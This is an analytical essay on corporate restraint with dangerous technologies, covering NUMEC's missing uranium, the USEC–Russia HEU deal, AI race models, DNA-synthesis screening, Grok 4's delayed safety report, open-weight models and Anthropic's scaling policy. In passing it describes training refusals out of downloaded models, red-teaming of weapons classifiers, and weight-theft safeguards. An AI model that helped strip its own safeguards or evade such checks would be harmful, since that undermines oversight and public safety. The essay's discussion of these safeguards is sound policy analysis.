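In 1955 the AEC considered whether to make licensees follow rules for guarding and counting the material, beyond those that protected health and safety. It decided against this. As GAO's *Review of Accountability Controls Over* (1967) explains, the AEC thought that "prudent businessmen" would look after something so valuable, especially as they had to pay for losses and could face severe criminal penalties for diverting it. (GAO is the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office.)

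Accidents were a separate worry because private insurers would cover only about $60 million per reactor, while a 1957 AEC study estimated that a severe accident could cause up to $7 billion of property damage. The Price-Anderson Act, passed that year, committed the government to paying up to $500 million more and capped total liability at $560 million. Under that cap, property owners would have recovered about 8% of their losses in the study's worst case.

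Supporters of the cap argued that the industry couldn't exist without it, since manufacturers wouldn't risk losing their companies to one accident. They were probably right. But DuPont had given up its profit when it accepted government protection, while Price-Anderson protected companies and let them keep theirs. Congress later moved most of the burden onto a pool that all reactor operators pay into, so each now has a financial stake in how carefully the others run their plants. Operators also inspect one another's plants.

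In 1964 Congress allowed private ownership of the material itself. Little of it had passed into private ownership by 1967, according to GAO, so most of the uranium in the NUMEC case was government property held by a private company.

### NUMEC's accounts

Zalman Shapiro, a chemist who had worked on the reactor for the first nuclear submarine, founded the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) in Apollo, Pennsylvania, in 1957. The investment company Apollo Industries backed it. NUMEC turned enriched uranium into reactor fuel and recovered uranium from other firms' scrap. It took on jobs that nobody had tried commercially, and it described one of them as "an extremely dirty and dusty process". New processes generated a lot of scrap, and NUMEC's workers often mixed scrap from different contracts.

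To check a plant like this, an accountant calculates the book inventory, which is the material received minus shipments and known losses up the stack, down the drain or in buried waste. Someone then weighs and samples what is actually there, and the difference is called "material unaccounted for". According to NUMEC's and the AEC's records, the company had received about 21,750 kg of uranium-235 by the end of 1966 and shipped 19,865 kg. Without any losses, 1,885 kg would have remained in the plant. NUMEC reported 1,625 kg, so it had lost 260 kg, some of it in known ways.

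A loss of 260 kg was only 1.2% of what NUMEC had received, and some gap is normal because nobody can measure dust and sludge exactly. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Security Programs* puts the unaccounted-for material at major commercial plants since 1955 at thousands of kilograms. But the International Atomic Energy Agency counts 25 kg of uranium-235 in HEU as roughly enough for a bomb, so a plant that handles tonnes of HEU can lose enough for several bombs while its percentage loss still looks acceptable.

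The AEC knew for years that NUMEC's uranium accounts were bad. In 1962 its inspectors found that NUMEC couldn't tell which part of the plant was losing uranium and hadn't counted its stock for over a year. The AEC's New York office complained that headquarters was judging the company by the standards for government plants, and preferred "generally accepted business standards". GAO said it knew of no such standards for nuclear material.

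The AEC mostly responded with suggestions. In April 1963 it called NUMEC's progress "very commendable." In April 1964 it called the company's controls inadequate, after inspectors found mislabelled containers and more uranium under some contracts than NUMEC was supposed to have. The AEC warned that it might stop NUMEC from receiving nuclear material. That autumn it postponed the audit half of its next survey to give a new accountability officer time to settle in, then cancelled the audit because too much time had passed.

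In the spring of 1965, NUMEC had to settle accounts on a contract to make fuel for a nuclear rocket engine. The AEC found 53 kg of uranium-235 missing on that job alone. NUMEC replied that inspectors had left out about 700 used air filters. It also dug up waste it had buried in 1962 and 1963 and found about 7.4 kg in it. In November, an AEC team put the plant's total loss since opening at 178 kg. The team could attribute 84.2 kg to known causes but could not explain the remaining 93.8 kg, enough for nearly four bombs at 25 kg each.

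The AEC based its 1955 policy on the assumption that the cost of losing uranium would make companies careful. But NUMEC's stock was worth about $12,000 per kilogram as fuel, so the unexplained 93.8 kg came to roughly $1.1 million. A government that wanted a bomb and couldn't make HEU would have valued it far more. NUMEC settled for $929,000 and stayed in business. A company can treat even a large fine of this kind as a business expense, and the fine doesn't recover the uranium.

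In 1967 GAO concluded that the AEC's use of its powers over NUMEC had been "less than clearly effective", and that a resident inspector would have been appropriate. That January, the AEC had already approved rules that required certain licensees to submit written procedures and count their material at least once a year.

### The theft hypothesis

Many people have suspected that someone at NUMEC sent the uranium to Israel for its nuclear weapons program. Nobody was ever charged, and Shapiro, who died in 2016, always denied it. In *The NUMEC Affair*, the former nuclear regulator Mattson presents the declassified files and argues that they contain strong but not conclusive evidence of a theft.

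His best evidence is chemical. According to several accounts, the CIA found traces of HEU near Israel's nuclear complex at Dimona with the signature of the US enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. If those traces were 97.7% enriched, as Mattson believes, they matched uranium that Portsmouth made only for the US Navy and that NUMEC processed. The HEU that the United States had legally sent to Israel was 93% enriched. A 97.7% reading would therefore be close to proof that American naval fuel had reached Israel, though it could have come from another American plant that worked on naval fuel. The CIA hasn't released the analysis, and the public knows about it from a former AEC chairman's notes, newspaper stories and interviews.

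In September 1968 four Israelis with intelligence connections visited the plant, officially to discuss plutonium-powered generators. One was Rafi Eitan, who later ran the spy Jonathan Pollard. Shapiro also met often with Israeli officials. In 1980 a former employee told the FBI that one night in 1965 he had seen workers loading canisters of the kind used for HEU onto a truck. He said that the shipping papers were for Israel and that a manager had threatened to fire him if he talked.

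This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The visit came three years after the AEC discovered the loss, and NUMEC had told the AEC about the visit. The witness spoke up 15 years late and had a grievance over his job. Charles Keller, who led the AEC's regional oversight of NUMEC's uranium accounts, thought that sloppy operations had probably caused the loss and that removing 50 kg would have taken a lot of collusion. His view later gained some support when the plant's last owner dismantled it. Workers recovered 95 kg of uranium-235 and measured about 31 kg more in the walls and floors.

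That still left about 337 kg missing over the plant's life, or 345 kg by a later Energy Department count. Some of it may be in the company's old waste dump, according to *Nuclear material doled out ‘like it was candy’ 50 years ago* (Thomas, 2017). The Energy Department contributed $30 million of defense money to the plant's cleanup, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1997).

The government investigated badly. When the FBI interviewed Shapiro in 1966 about whether he should register as a foreign agent, it didn't ask him about the uranium. GAO reviewed the affair in 1978 and said it couldn't tell whether a theft had taken place, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified*. FBI agents told GAO they had circumstantial information but no substantive proof. The FBI and CIA repeatedly refused to give GAO documents, and GAO disputed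 their legal authority to refuse. GAO also found that the FBI hadn't focused on a possible theft until May 1976, almost 11 years after the loss came to light, in a passage quoted by the Institute for Research: Middle East Policy, a group critical of pro-Israel advocacy.

Two former nuclear officials, Gilinsky and Mattson, have since gone further than GAO. In *Did Israel steal bomb-grade uranium from the United States?* (2014), they say the evidence persuaded them that Israel stole the uranium, and Gilinsky calls this conclusion beyond reasonable doubt in *Sometimes Major Violations of Nuclear Security Get Ignored*. That seems too strong while the CIA's sample is still secret. Theft may well be the best explanation for part of the loss, but bad housekeeping clearly explains another part.

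Which side is right hardly matters for judging NUMEC as a custodian. In 1966 AEC staff told the commissioners that their accounting system relied on "a presumption of honesty and financial responsibility" and might miss a deliberate theft. Keller, who doubted that a theft had occurred, said that if he wanted to steal nuclear material he would use exactly this kind of sloppy operation. In 1977 the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over licensing from the AEC, decided that regulators had to assume a theft could have happened and design their rules accordingly.

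### USEC and the Russian warheads

After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia had hundreds of tonnes of highly enriched uranium (HEU) and little money to guard it. In February 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of it over 20 years, enough for about 20,000 warheads at 25 kg each. Russian plants would dilute it into low-enriched fuel for American power stations. In theory, disarmament would pay for itself, because utilities needed the fuel anyway.

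Each government appointed an agent to handle the trade. The American agent was the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), which Congress had created from the Energy Department's enrichment business and planned to privatize. USEC was therefore buying from Russia the same product it made at its own plants in Ohio and Kentucky.

Enrichment companies charge by the separative work unit, a measure of the effort needed to raise the share of uranium-235. Making a kilogram of the fuel in the deal takes about 10 kg of natural uranium and six separative work units. The first contract, in 1994, priced the uranium at $28.50 per kilogram and enrichment at $82.10 per unit, or about $780 per kilogram of fuel. The 500 tonnes of HEU would make around 15,000 tonnes of fuel, worth about $12 billion at these prices.

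From 1997 USEC paid Russia only for the enrichment work. At the full rate of 30 tonnes of HEU a year, that meant about 5.5 million units of enrichment work annually. If USEC resold them at the market price, it lost about $5.5 million a year for every dollar that price was below the one it had agreed with Russia. Russian deliveries also reduced the work at USEC's own plants, which had large fixed costs. A national-security official would want as much Russian uranium as possible, as soon as possible, but USEC's managers had good reason to want less of it, or to want it cheaper, and above all to keep it away from competitors.

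Joseph Stiglitz, who chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers from 1995 to 1997, objected to the sale. He argued that a private USEC would have an incentive to keep Russian uranium out of the market, which conflicted with the goal of keeping bomb material away from thieves and hostile states. According to his later account, USEC had already turned down a Russian offer of additional uranium and kept it quiet. If so, the conflict began while the government still owned the company, because USEC was preparing for its sale and good profits would raise the price.

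The administration went ahead with the sale. The Treasury decided that a public share offering met Congress's conditions and completed it in July 1998, according to a U.S. House of Representatives hearing. The government raised about $1.9 billion. Clinton set up an Enrichment Oversight Committee, whose first objective listed in the U.S. Code (2014) was full implementation of the Russian deal. The U.S. Code also required the sale to provide for the company's "long-term viability".

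Almost at once, USEC's plan to sell a large stock of uranium it had received from the government pushed prices down, just as Russia was trying to sell the natural uranium it got back under the deal. Congress provided $325 million that autumn to buy Russia's unsold uranium. The Arms Control Association's *Privatizing U.S. National Security* warned that shipments would end, perhaps for good, unless the government took back the responsibility it had given away.

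By late 1999 the market price of enrichment had fallen, and USEC said it could lose $200 million to $300 million on the deal. Its chief executive, William Timbers, complained that the company shouldn't have to "subsidize national security", according to The Nation's *Insider Enrichment*. Its lobbyist wrote to the White House that USEC's legal duties to its shareholders might force it to quit as agent. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson dared it to resign and prepared to appoint a replacement, which would have created a major competitor for USEC. USEC stayed, and the government gave it a $115 million subsidy, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

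In July 2000 Russia's nuclear energy minister, Yevgeny Adamov, told an Energy Department advisory board that he was afraid USEC, an "economically ineffective company," would blame the agreement for its losses. Government Executive (2001) reported that Washington could look for another company or return the job to the Energy Department, and that the second option would cost taxpayers billions. USEC, which the government had sold, had also announced that it would stop enriching uranium at one of its two plants, in Ohio. According to GAO, the Energy Department planned to spend $630 million on measures that included keeping the Ohio plant on standby for five years.

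In 2001 Thomas Neff, the physicist who had first proposed buying the Russian uranium, attacked the arrangement in the Arms Control Association's *Decision Time for the HEU Deal*. USEC had filed a trade complaint against its European competitors. If USEC won while still controlling the Russian supply and American production, it would have monopoly power over the U.S. nuclear fuel supply.

Defenders of privatization said USEC's interests matched the government's. The Arms Control Association's *A Response to Thomas Neff’s ‘Decision Time for the HEU Deal’* argued that only USEC had the customers, stocks, staff and money to run an $8 billion program over 20 years. A writer in Nuclear Engineering International added that so much Russian material was coming onto the market that USEC needed to remain the agent for its own sake, and that it could complete the program at no cost to the government.

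The "no cost" claim doesn't fit well with $115 million in subsidy, but the defenders were right about the result. In 2002 the two sides replaced the fixed prices with a market-linked formula, which removed much of USEC's reason to quit. The deal ran until 2013 and disposed of the full 500 tonnes, according to the Columbia Climate School's *Fletcher Newton Oral History* (2026). The contract had to be amended many times, and a filing by Centrus Energy, USEC's successor, lists an Amendment No. 20 from June 2012.

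USEC closed its last enrichment plant in 2013, failed to get a federal loan guarantee for a new one, and filed for bankruptcy in March 2014. It emerged that September as Centrus. If USEC had collapsed ten years earlier, the government would have had to find a new agent in the middle of the program.

### How they do on the five tests

NUMEC had the worst custody record of the three, as inspectors couldn't tell whether missing material had been stolen or spilled. DuPont kept its plutonium work in a separate division for secrecy, and the Army guarded the sites. USEC's custody is harder to judge because it never handled the warhead material, which the Russians diluted before it left Russia.

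DuPont was also the most competent of the three, though some of its speed came from practices that harmed people downwind of Hanford. NUMEC had able scientists, and Shapiro's work on submarine fuel was excellent, but the company couldn't keep accurate records of its nuclear material. A frontier AI developer could have the same weakness, since a company can be good at training models without being good at logging who has accessed the weights.

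None of the companies is a clear example of restraint. DuPont's decision to give up a growing weapons business in 1946 is impressive, but during the war the company never had to choose between safety and profit. NUMEC kept taking unfamiliar work while its records were in disorder. A company's willingness to walk away is useful only if leaving makes people safer. USEC threatened to stop in order to get better terms, and stopping would have left more HEU in Russia.

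Accountability depended on whether the government could do without the company. Richardson's threat worked because he had started to look for a replacement. The AEC could have cut off NUMEC's uranium, but it was also responsible for promoting the nuclear industry, and it kept sending suggestions instead. In 1974 Congress split the AEC, partly to separate promotion from regulation. The US government now has both jobs in AI, since it wants American companies to win and wants to supervise them.

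Verification was easiest in the Russian deal because the two governments agreed on monitoring themselves instead of leaving it to their agents. American monitors could visit the Russian plants and check the blending. At NUMEC the only evidence was the company's own records and a pile of scrap, but an honest count could still reveal a loss. Counting would not reveal that model weights had been copied, so an inspector would have to look for signs of it in access logs and network traffic. The company would control both unless a regulator had arranged otherwise beforehand.

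## How competition rewards the least careful firm

DuPont had no competitor in making plutonium, so it could add 500 spare tubes to a reactor without losing a customer. AI developers have several competitors, so if one spends an extra month on safety, another may release a better model in the meantime.

### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a small mathematical model of this pressure. They designed it for a race to build the first very powerful AI, but they think it also applies to other technologies where being first brings a large advantage.

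Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the team minds a rival's win. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Between companies, enmity is probably mostly about money. It is low if the runner-up can still earn a good living, and high if the winner takes nearly all the customers.

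Suppose everyone knows how capable everyone else is, and the leader is ahead by L. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can only win by choosing slightly less than s − L, because it has to make up the whole lead by taking less care. Winning that way is worth about s − L to it. If it holds back, the leader wins and succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up. So undercutting pays when

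s − L > s(1 − e), or, after rearranging, s > L/e.

The leader can therefore take precautions up to L/e before the runner-up has a reason to undercut it. If L/e is more than 1, the leader can take every precaution. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result without the algebra.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity is 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. In the second case, the runner-up could win by cutting its own safety to 0.2, for an expected payoff of 0.2. If it holds back, its expected payoff is 0.4 × 0.5, which is also 0.2, so it gains nothing by cutting safety.

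Nobody in this example wants a disaster, but the teams could reach this point by small steps, with the runner-up trimming its precautions, the leader trimming its own to stay ahead, and so on. At enmity 0.5, both end up worse off than if neither had started trimming. The leader expects 0.4 instead of 1, and the runner-up expects 0.2 instead of 0.5. The leader's care depends on the size of its lead and how bad losing would be, not on the good character of its managers.

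More competitors raise the chance of disaster. If teams draw their capabilities at random between 0 and 1, and enmity is 1, the paper's formula gives a 67% chance of disaster with two teams and 83% with five, because the gap between the top two teams tends to be smaller when there are more teams. Nobody knows how to measure a company's precautions on the same scale as its talent, so these figures aren't forecasts.

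Oddly, the chances of disaster in the model fall to 50% with two teams and 80% with five if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. This weakens the case for openness among AI companies, because published test scores show each company how close its rivals are. But the result is about knowing rivals' capabilities, and outsiders mainly need to check precautions. Secrecy can also undermine agreements, which this model leaves out. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace, presumably because neither can be sure that the other has slowed down.

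### Whether firms have to race

Other models leave more room for restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a full pause to full speed, while safety research advances in the background. The danger grows as the leading firm's technology gets further ahead of what safety research can handle. Evenly matched firms can pause together unless their technology is already too far ahead, in which case they race. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient firms all favor pausing. But racing is still possible even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

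*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects to treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. It argues that people overestimate the prize, and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race too. If so, a company that understood its own interests would slow down. But this argument would persuade only managers who believe in the danger, because a manager who thinks a disaster is very unlikely will mostly notice the sales lost by slowing down.

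Armstrong and colleagues leave out several things that might make a real company more careful. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, one reader suggested adding a government regulator. Another point made there was that an AI may have to be safe in some respects to be useful. Customers do pay for some kinds of safety. A bank, for example, wants a model that won't leak its records or invent figures. But the bank gets nothing extra for its money when the model refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen.

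Liability would make a company more careful if it expected to pay for the harm it caused. But a severe pandemic could cost far more than any company owns, and a court would have trouble determining which chatbot had helped the attacker. Reputation can also restrain a company if outsiders can see how careful it is.

*To regulate or not* (2019) presents another race model, in which careful developers have higher costs and move more slowly, while careless ones bear the risk themselves. That would give even a selfish company some reason to be careful. This reason is much weaker for biological weapons, which would mostly harm people unconnected to the company.

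In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner can cause a disaster, and for weapons this may be the model's most important limitation. Someone who wants help with a weapon could get it from the world's fifth-best AI model if that model is good enough and its developer has been careless.

### Companies that make DNA to order

Gene-synthesis companies have faced a milder form of this competition for two decades. A customer sends a genetic sequence as text, and the company makes the DNA and ships it. Laboratories use it to develop vaccines, gene therapies and crops. A gene-length order typically costs $70 to $210, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026). Almost anyone who wanted to engineer a pandemic virus would need synthetic DNA too. Sentinel Bio staff, who wrote the essay, assessed more than 200 other places to intervene with their research partners and found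 none as promising as DNA synthesis. Sentinel Bio funds screening projects, so its staff have a stake in that conclusion.

In 2006 a buyer got a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier without adequate vetting, as Mehta and Hopkins (2026) note in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. Three years later, five companies with about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to screen orders and buyers, according to ATUM's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*.

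A member company compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Jason Gammack, whose own company screens orders, calls this arrangement "largely an honor system" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*.

Free software can check a sequence at little cost, but checking the buyer takes more work because someone has to look at publications, employers and sanctions lists. IFP cites a study that put the cost of checking a buyer at $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance. For a new customer who places a single order, $14.04 is between 7% and 20% of the price. Repeat customers presumably cost less to check per order, but an ambiguous sequence can take up a skilled biologist's time. Screening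 also delays some orders and occasionally makes a company turn business away.

Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, interviewed DNA suppliers and the scientists who buy from them. Nearly all said the biggest cost was uncertainty about how much screening is enough. Suppliers didn't know whether they were spending more on screening than their competitors. A clear rule could therefore save careful companies money even if it demanded no more than they already do.

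A supplier that skips screening can charge less and deliver sooner, and Gammack warns that it may win the order. The pressure grows as DNA gets cheaper, because screening becomes a larger share of the price. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* already found that companies that screened were having more trouble competing on cost. IFP adds that suppliers themselves benefit little from screening. No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon, and if someone did, investigators might struggle to trace the DNA to its manufacturer. Most of the benefit of screening goes to the public, which doesn't pay for it.

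Careless firms haven't driven out careful ones, however. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that campaigns for screening, estimates that consortium members have about 80% of the world market. Hovde and colleagues explain that about four large companies control much of the bulk trade through economies of scale, while smaller ones compete on difficult sequences, so the cost of screening rarely decides who succeeds. A careless minority seems to persist, but the market doesn't look like a race to the bottom. Firms that screen seem to hold about the same share as in 2009, although capacity and market share aren't quite the same measure.

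Screening looks less common when measured by company than by order. More than 700 suppliers are known worldwide, and only a small fraction have publicly identifiable screening, according to *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026). Some of the others may screen without advertising it. But IFP reports that independent testers found weak screening at some companies that had officially declared that they screened.

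IFP disputes the common view that one careless supplier makes other companies' screening useless. It modelled a buyer with bad intentions who might give up before ordering, find a supplier that doesn't screen, get past a weak check, or be reported and caught. In the model, raising the share of companies that screen from 10% to 20% had almost no benefit. The benefit rose quickly once the share passed 50% to 60%, and IFP set a target of more than 80% of companies by 2030.

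The paper compares DNA screening with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let police track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves couldn't tell which ones did. A buyer who can't tell which DNA suppliers screen takes a similar risk with every order. This is a good argument, but it depends on buyers not knowing which suppliers screen and on police following up reports. The paper's results also come from its own model, which uses probabilities that nobody can observe directly.

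### Rules for DNA suppliers

Many suppliers now want the government to make screening compulsory, which would stop competitors from saving money by skipping it. In June 2026, researchers, technologists and former officials made the same request in an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI was among those who called for it, according to IFP. His support makes sense on the merits, but it is also convenient for an AI company to have suppliers guard the last step before a weapon.

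The US government has moved furthest in practice. In 2024 it began telling researchers with federal life-science grants to buy only from suppliers that said they screened orders. On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced this rule with a stricter policy, 15 months after its own deadline, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Suppliers to these researchers will have to use software that a federal standards agency has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The agency will also test suppliers by trying to get past their screening. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and may be barred from federal grants for up to five years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that print DNA in a customer's own laboratory. It takes full effect in October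 2027.

But a laboratory without federal money can still buy from any supplier, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to change. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would close that gap by having the Commerce Department require all gene-synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The House has its own bill, and Congress had passed neither by mid-November.

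Britain relies on voluntary guidance from October 2024. It tells suppliers to verify the customer's identity for every order and to ask for updated information every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reported that in August 2026 ministers were considering a law. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed compulsory screening for every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. Seventeen years after the leading companies agreed on the precautions a supplier should take, suppliers in all of these places can still mostly choose not to take them.

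One objection to compulsory screening is that it would protect large companies from small ones. Hovde and colleagues reply that screening tools are cheap or free and that scale is already a much bigger barrier to new companies. Two of them work for an advocacy group that wants the mandate, but the reply is convincing for DNA. Mehta and Hopkins, who also favor a mandate, still count this protection of large companies as a risk. The reply is less convincing for AI, where David Sacks has made the same objection to Amodei's proposals, because no free program can determine whether a developer's model could help someone make a weapon.

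A mandate in one country may also send buyers to cheaper suppliers abroad. Government rules on what buyers may purchase partly avoid this and can make screening profitable, because foreign suppliers must screen to sell to American research customers. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had adopted a better screening tool for this reason.

### Grok 4

Buyers of AI models have had less reason to ask about safety testing. On 9 July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4, which it presented as one of the most capable models in the world. It didn't publish a system card, the report on testing and risks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually release with a major model. Outsiders couldn't tell whether xAI had tested if the model could help someone make biological weapons, or what any tests had found.

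Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working at OpenAI, publicly called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and a safety researcher at Anthropic called the release reckless. Both worked for companies that would gain if customers distrusted Grok, and Barak acknowledged this conflict of interest. Safety reporting elsewhere in the industry was also inconsistent. That spring, Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before its safety report, and OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

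Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, replied that xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI had not published the results. On 20 August, six weeks after the release, it issued a model card with information that outsiders would have wanted on 9 July. In it, xAI reported that Grok 4 had outscored human experts on a test of virology troubleshooting, and described filters for requests about biological and chemical weapons.

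The delay doesn't seem to have hurt xAI much. Five days after the release, the Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, the same ceiling as its contracts with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Officials must have been working on the contracts well before then, so they weren't rewarding xAI for the missing report, but it didn't stop them from going ahead.

It is hard to say how much xAI gained by launching without a safety report, but it probably saved the weeks needed to write up tests it had already run. More worryingly, companies may skip the tests themselves when nobody expects to see the results. California has since legally required large developers to produce safety reports.

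Outside ratings still show a gap between the companies. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI and thinks the whole industry is moving too fast, asks a panel of experts to grade them. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+. Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI and Meta got a D. No company got better than a D for its preparations to control AI that might threaten humanity's survival. The experts rely heavily on what companies publish or tell the institute, so a company can raise its grade by disclosing more without being more careful.

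### When a similar model is free to download

Everything so far concerns companies that keep control of what they sell. xAI could add filters to Grok 4 after release because it ran the model on its own servers. The developer of an open-weight model can't add filters to copies that others have already downloaded.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. Anthropic released two successors to Mythos 5 within about five months, so at that pace a model four months behind is one or two versions behind. If a closed model can help a novice make a known weapon, an open one may be able to do the same a few months later. Users can try to train out the open model's refusals, and nobody monitors their requests.

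The problem is worse with AI models than with DNA suppliers. The LoJack argument works for DNA because a buyer with bad intentions can't safely find out which suppliers screen orders. But anyone can look up which AI models are open, download one and test it as often as they like without alerting anybody. So even if 80% of AI developers were careful, the other 20% could supply everyone who wanted a model without safeguards.

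The four-month figure describes general ability. The gap in virology could be shorter, or it could be longer, particularly if the developers of open models leave dangerous material out of the training data. Some open models also do better on public tests than in real use, which would make the practical gap longer than it looks. A large model needs expensive hardware, although people can rent it by the hour.

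A careful company's safeguards still do some good. They keep criminals from using the best models, which matters most for the newest abilities, and they give everyone else time to prepare. A few months can be valuable in cybersecurity, because defenders can use the closed model to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as good. There are fewer quick fixes in biology, because the human immune system can't be updated like software and a new vaccine takes much longer than four months to reach most of the world.

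Restraint in building new models is harder to value than safeguards on existing ones. If the makers of open models would reach the same abilities on their own, a company that pauses alone mainly gives up its lead. In February 2026, Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. But if the makers of open models depend on copying the leaders' methods or training on their outputs, a pause by one leader would slow them too, and would be worth a good deal more than Anthropic's argument implies. Both views are probably true to some extent, and a company under pressure to release its next model has an obvious reason to prefer the first view.

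The extra months gained by a careful company are useful only if someone else acts in time. The White House issued its DNA policy in November 2026, and the policy takes full effect 11 months later. If Epoch's estimate holds, open-weight models will match the best closed models of November 2026 by about March 2027, seven months before the policy takes full effect.

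## Anthropic's promise to pause and its withdrawal

Anthropic's record is unusually useful evidence about restraint because the company wrote down in advance when it would stop. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, included a promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic removed the promise 29 months later, in February 2026, and had not announced a pause under it by then.

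### The 2023 promise

Under the policy, if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, Anthropic had to have certain safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic (2023) based these AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It put Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, meaning that it showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but was too unreliable to help an attacker much. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive on its own. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

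Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to be able to protect its weights from theft. Before anyone used the model, world-class experts had to try to get seriously dangerous help from it and fail. The model's refusals could not lower its rating, because a thief could probably train them away for less than 1% of the original training cost.

The testing schedule included a safety margin. Anthropic would test a model each time its "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also accounts for better methods, grew fourfold. It aimed for the tests to trigger a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which the model would become dangerous. If the warning level were 1 unit, the danger would start at 6. A model tested at 0.99 would not trigger the warning, but its next test would come at 3.96, which is still below 6.

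If the alarm went off and the safeguards for the next level were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue. Otherwise it would pause training and study the model. After a false alarm, it would write better tests and update the policy before resuming. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the safeguards existed. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would restrict access to the weights and its executives would consider deleting them.

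Anthropic told the British government in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that the commitment to pause was perhaps the most notable part of the policy. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

In a footnote, Anthropic said it would judge its models as if other companies' models didn't exist, to avoid a "race to the bottom". A competitor's dangerous model would therefore not justify Anthropic releasing one. Anthropic made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. Even then, it would consult governments before loosening its rules and explain its decision publicly as far as possible.

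The policy's weakness was that nobody outside Anthropic could enforce it. The board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects part of the board and has no financial stake in the company. Anthropic had to publish changes before they took effect, but outsiders couldn't prevent them.

### Claude Opus 4 and the rules before it

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and switched on ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. It had decided that it couldn't clearly rule out that the model could help someone with an ordinary science degree make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, though it hadn't shown that the model could. It had ruled this out for every earlier model. In one Anthropic trial, people using Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high on plans for acquiring a bioweapon as people who had only the internet.

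Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI models that check requests and answers and block those that look like weapons work. It paid people to find ways around the classifiers, and exempted some vetted users who had a good reason to ask. It also limited how fast data could leave the systems holding the model's weights. The weights are so large that copying them over a slow connection gives a security team time to notice a theft.

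The policy worked as intended, and Anthropic deserves credit for acting before it had proof. Anthropic (2026) later wrote that the policy had pushed it to develop the classifiers, and that it had managed ASL-3 at a reasonable cost. But that also made the episode only a mild test of restraint. Because the safeguards were ready in time, Anthropic never had to choose between keeping its promise and proceeding with its next model.

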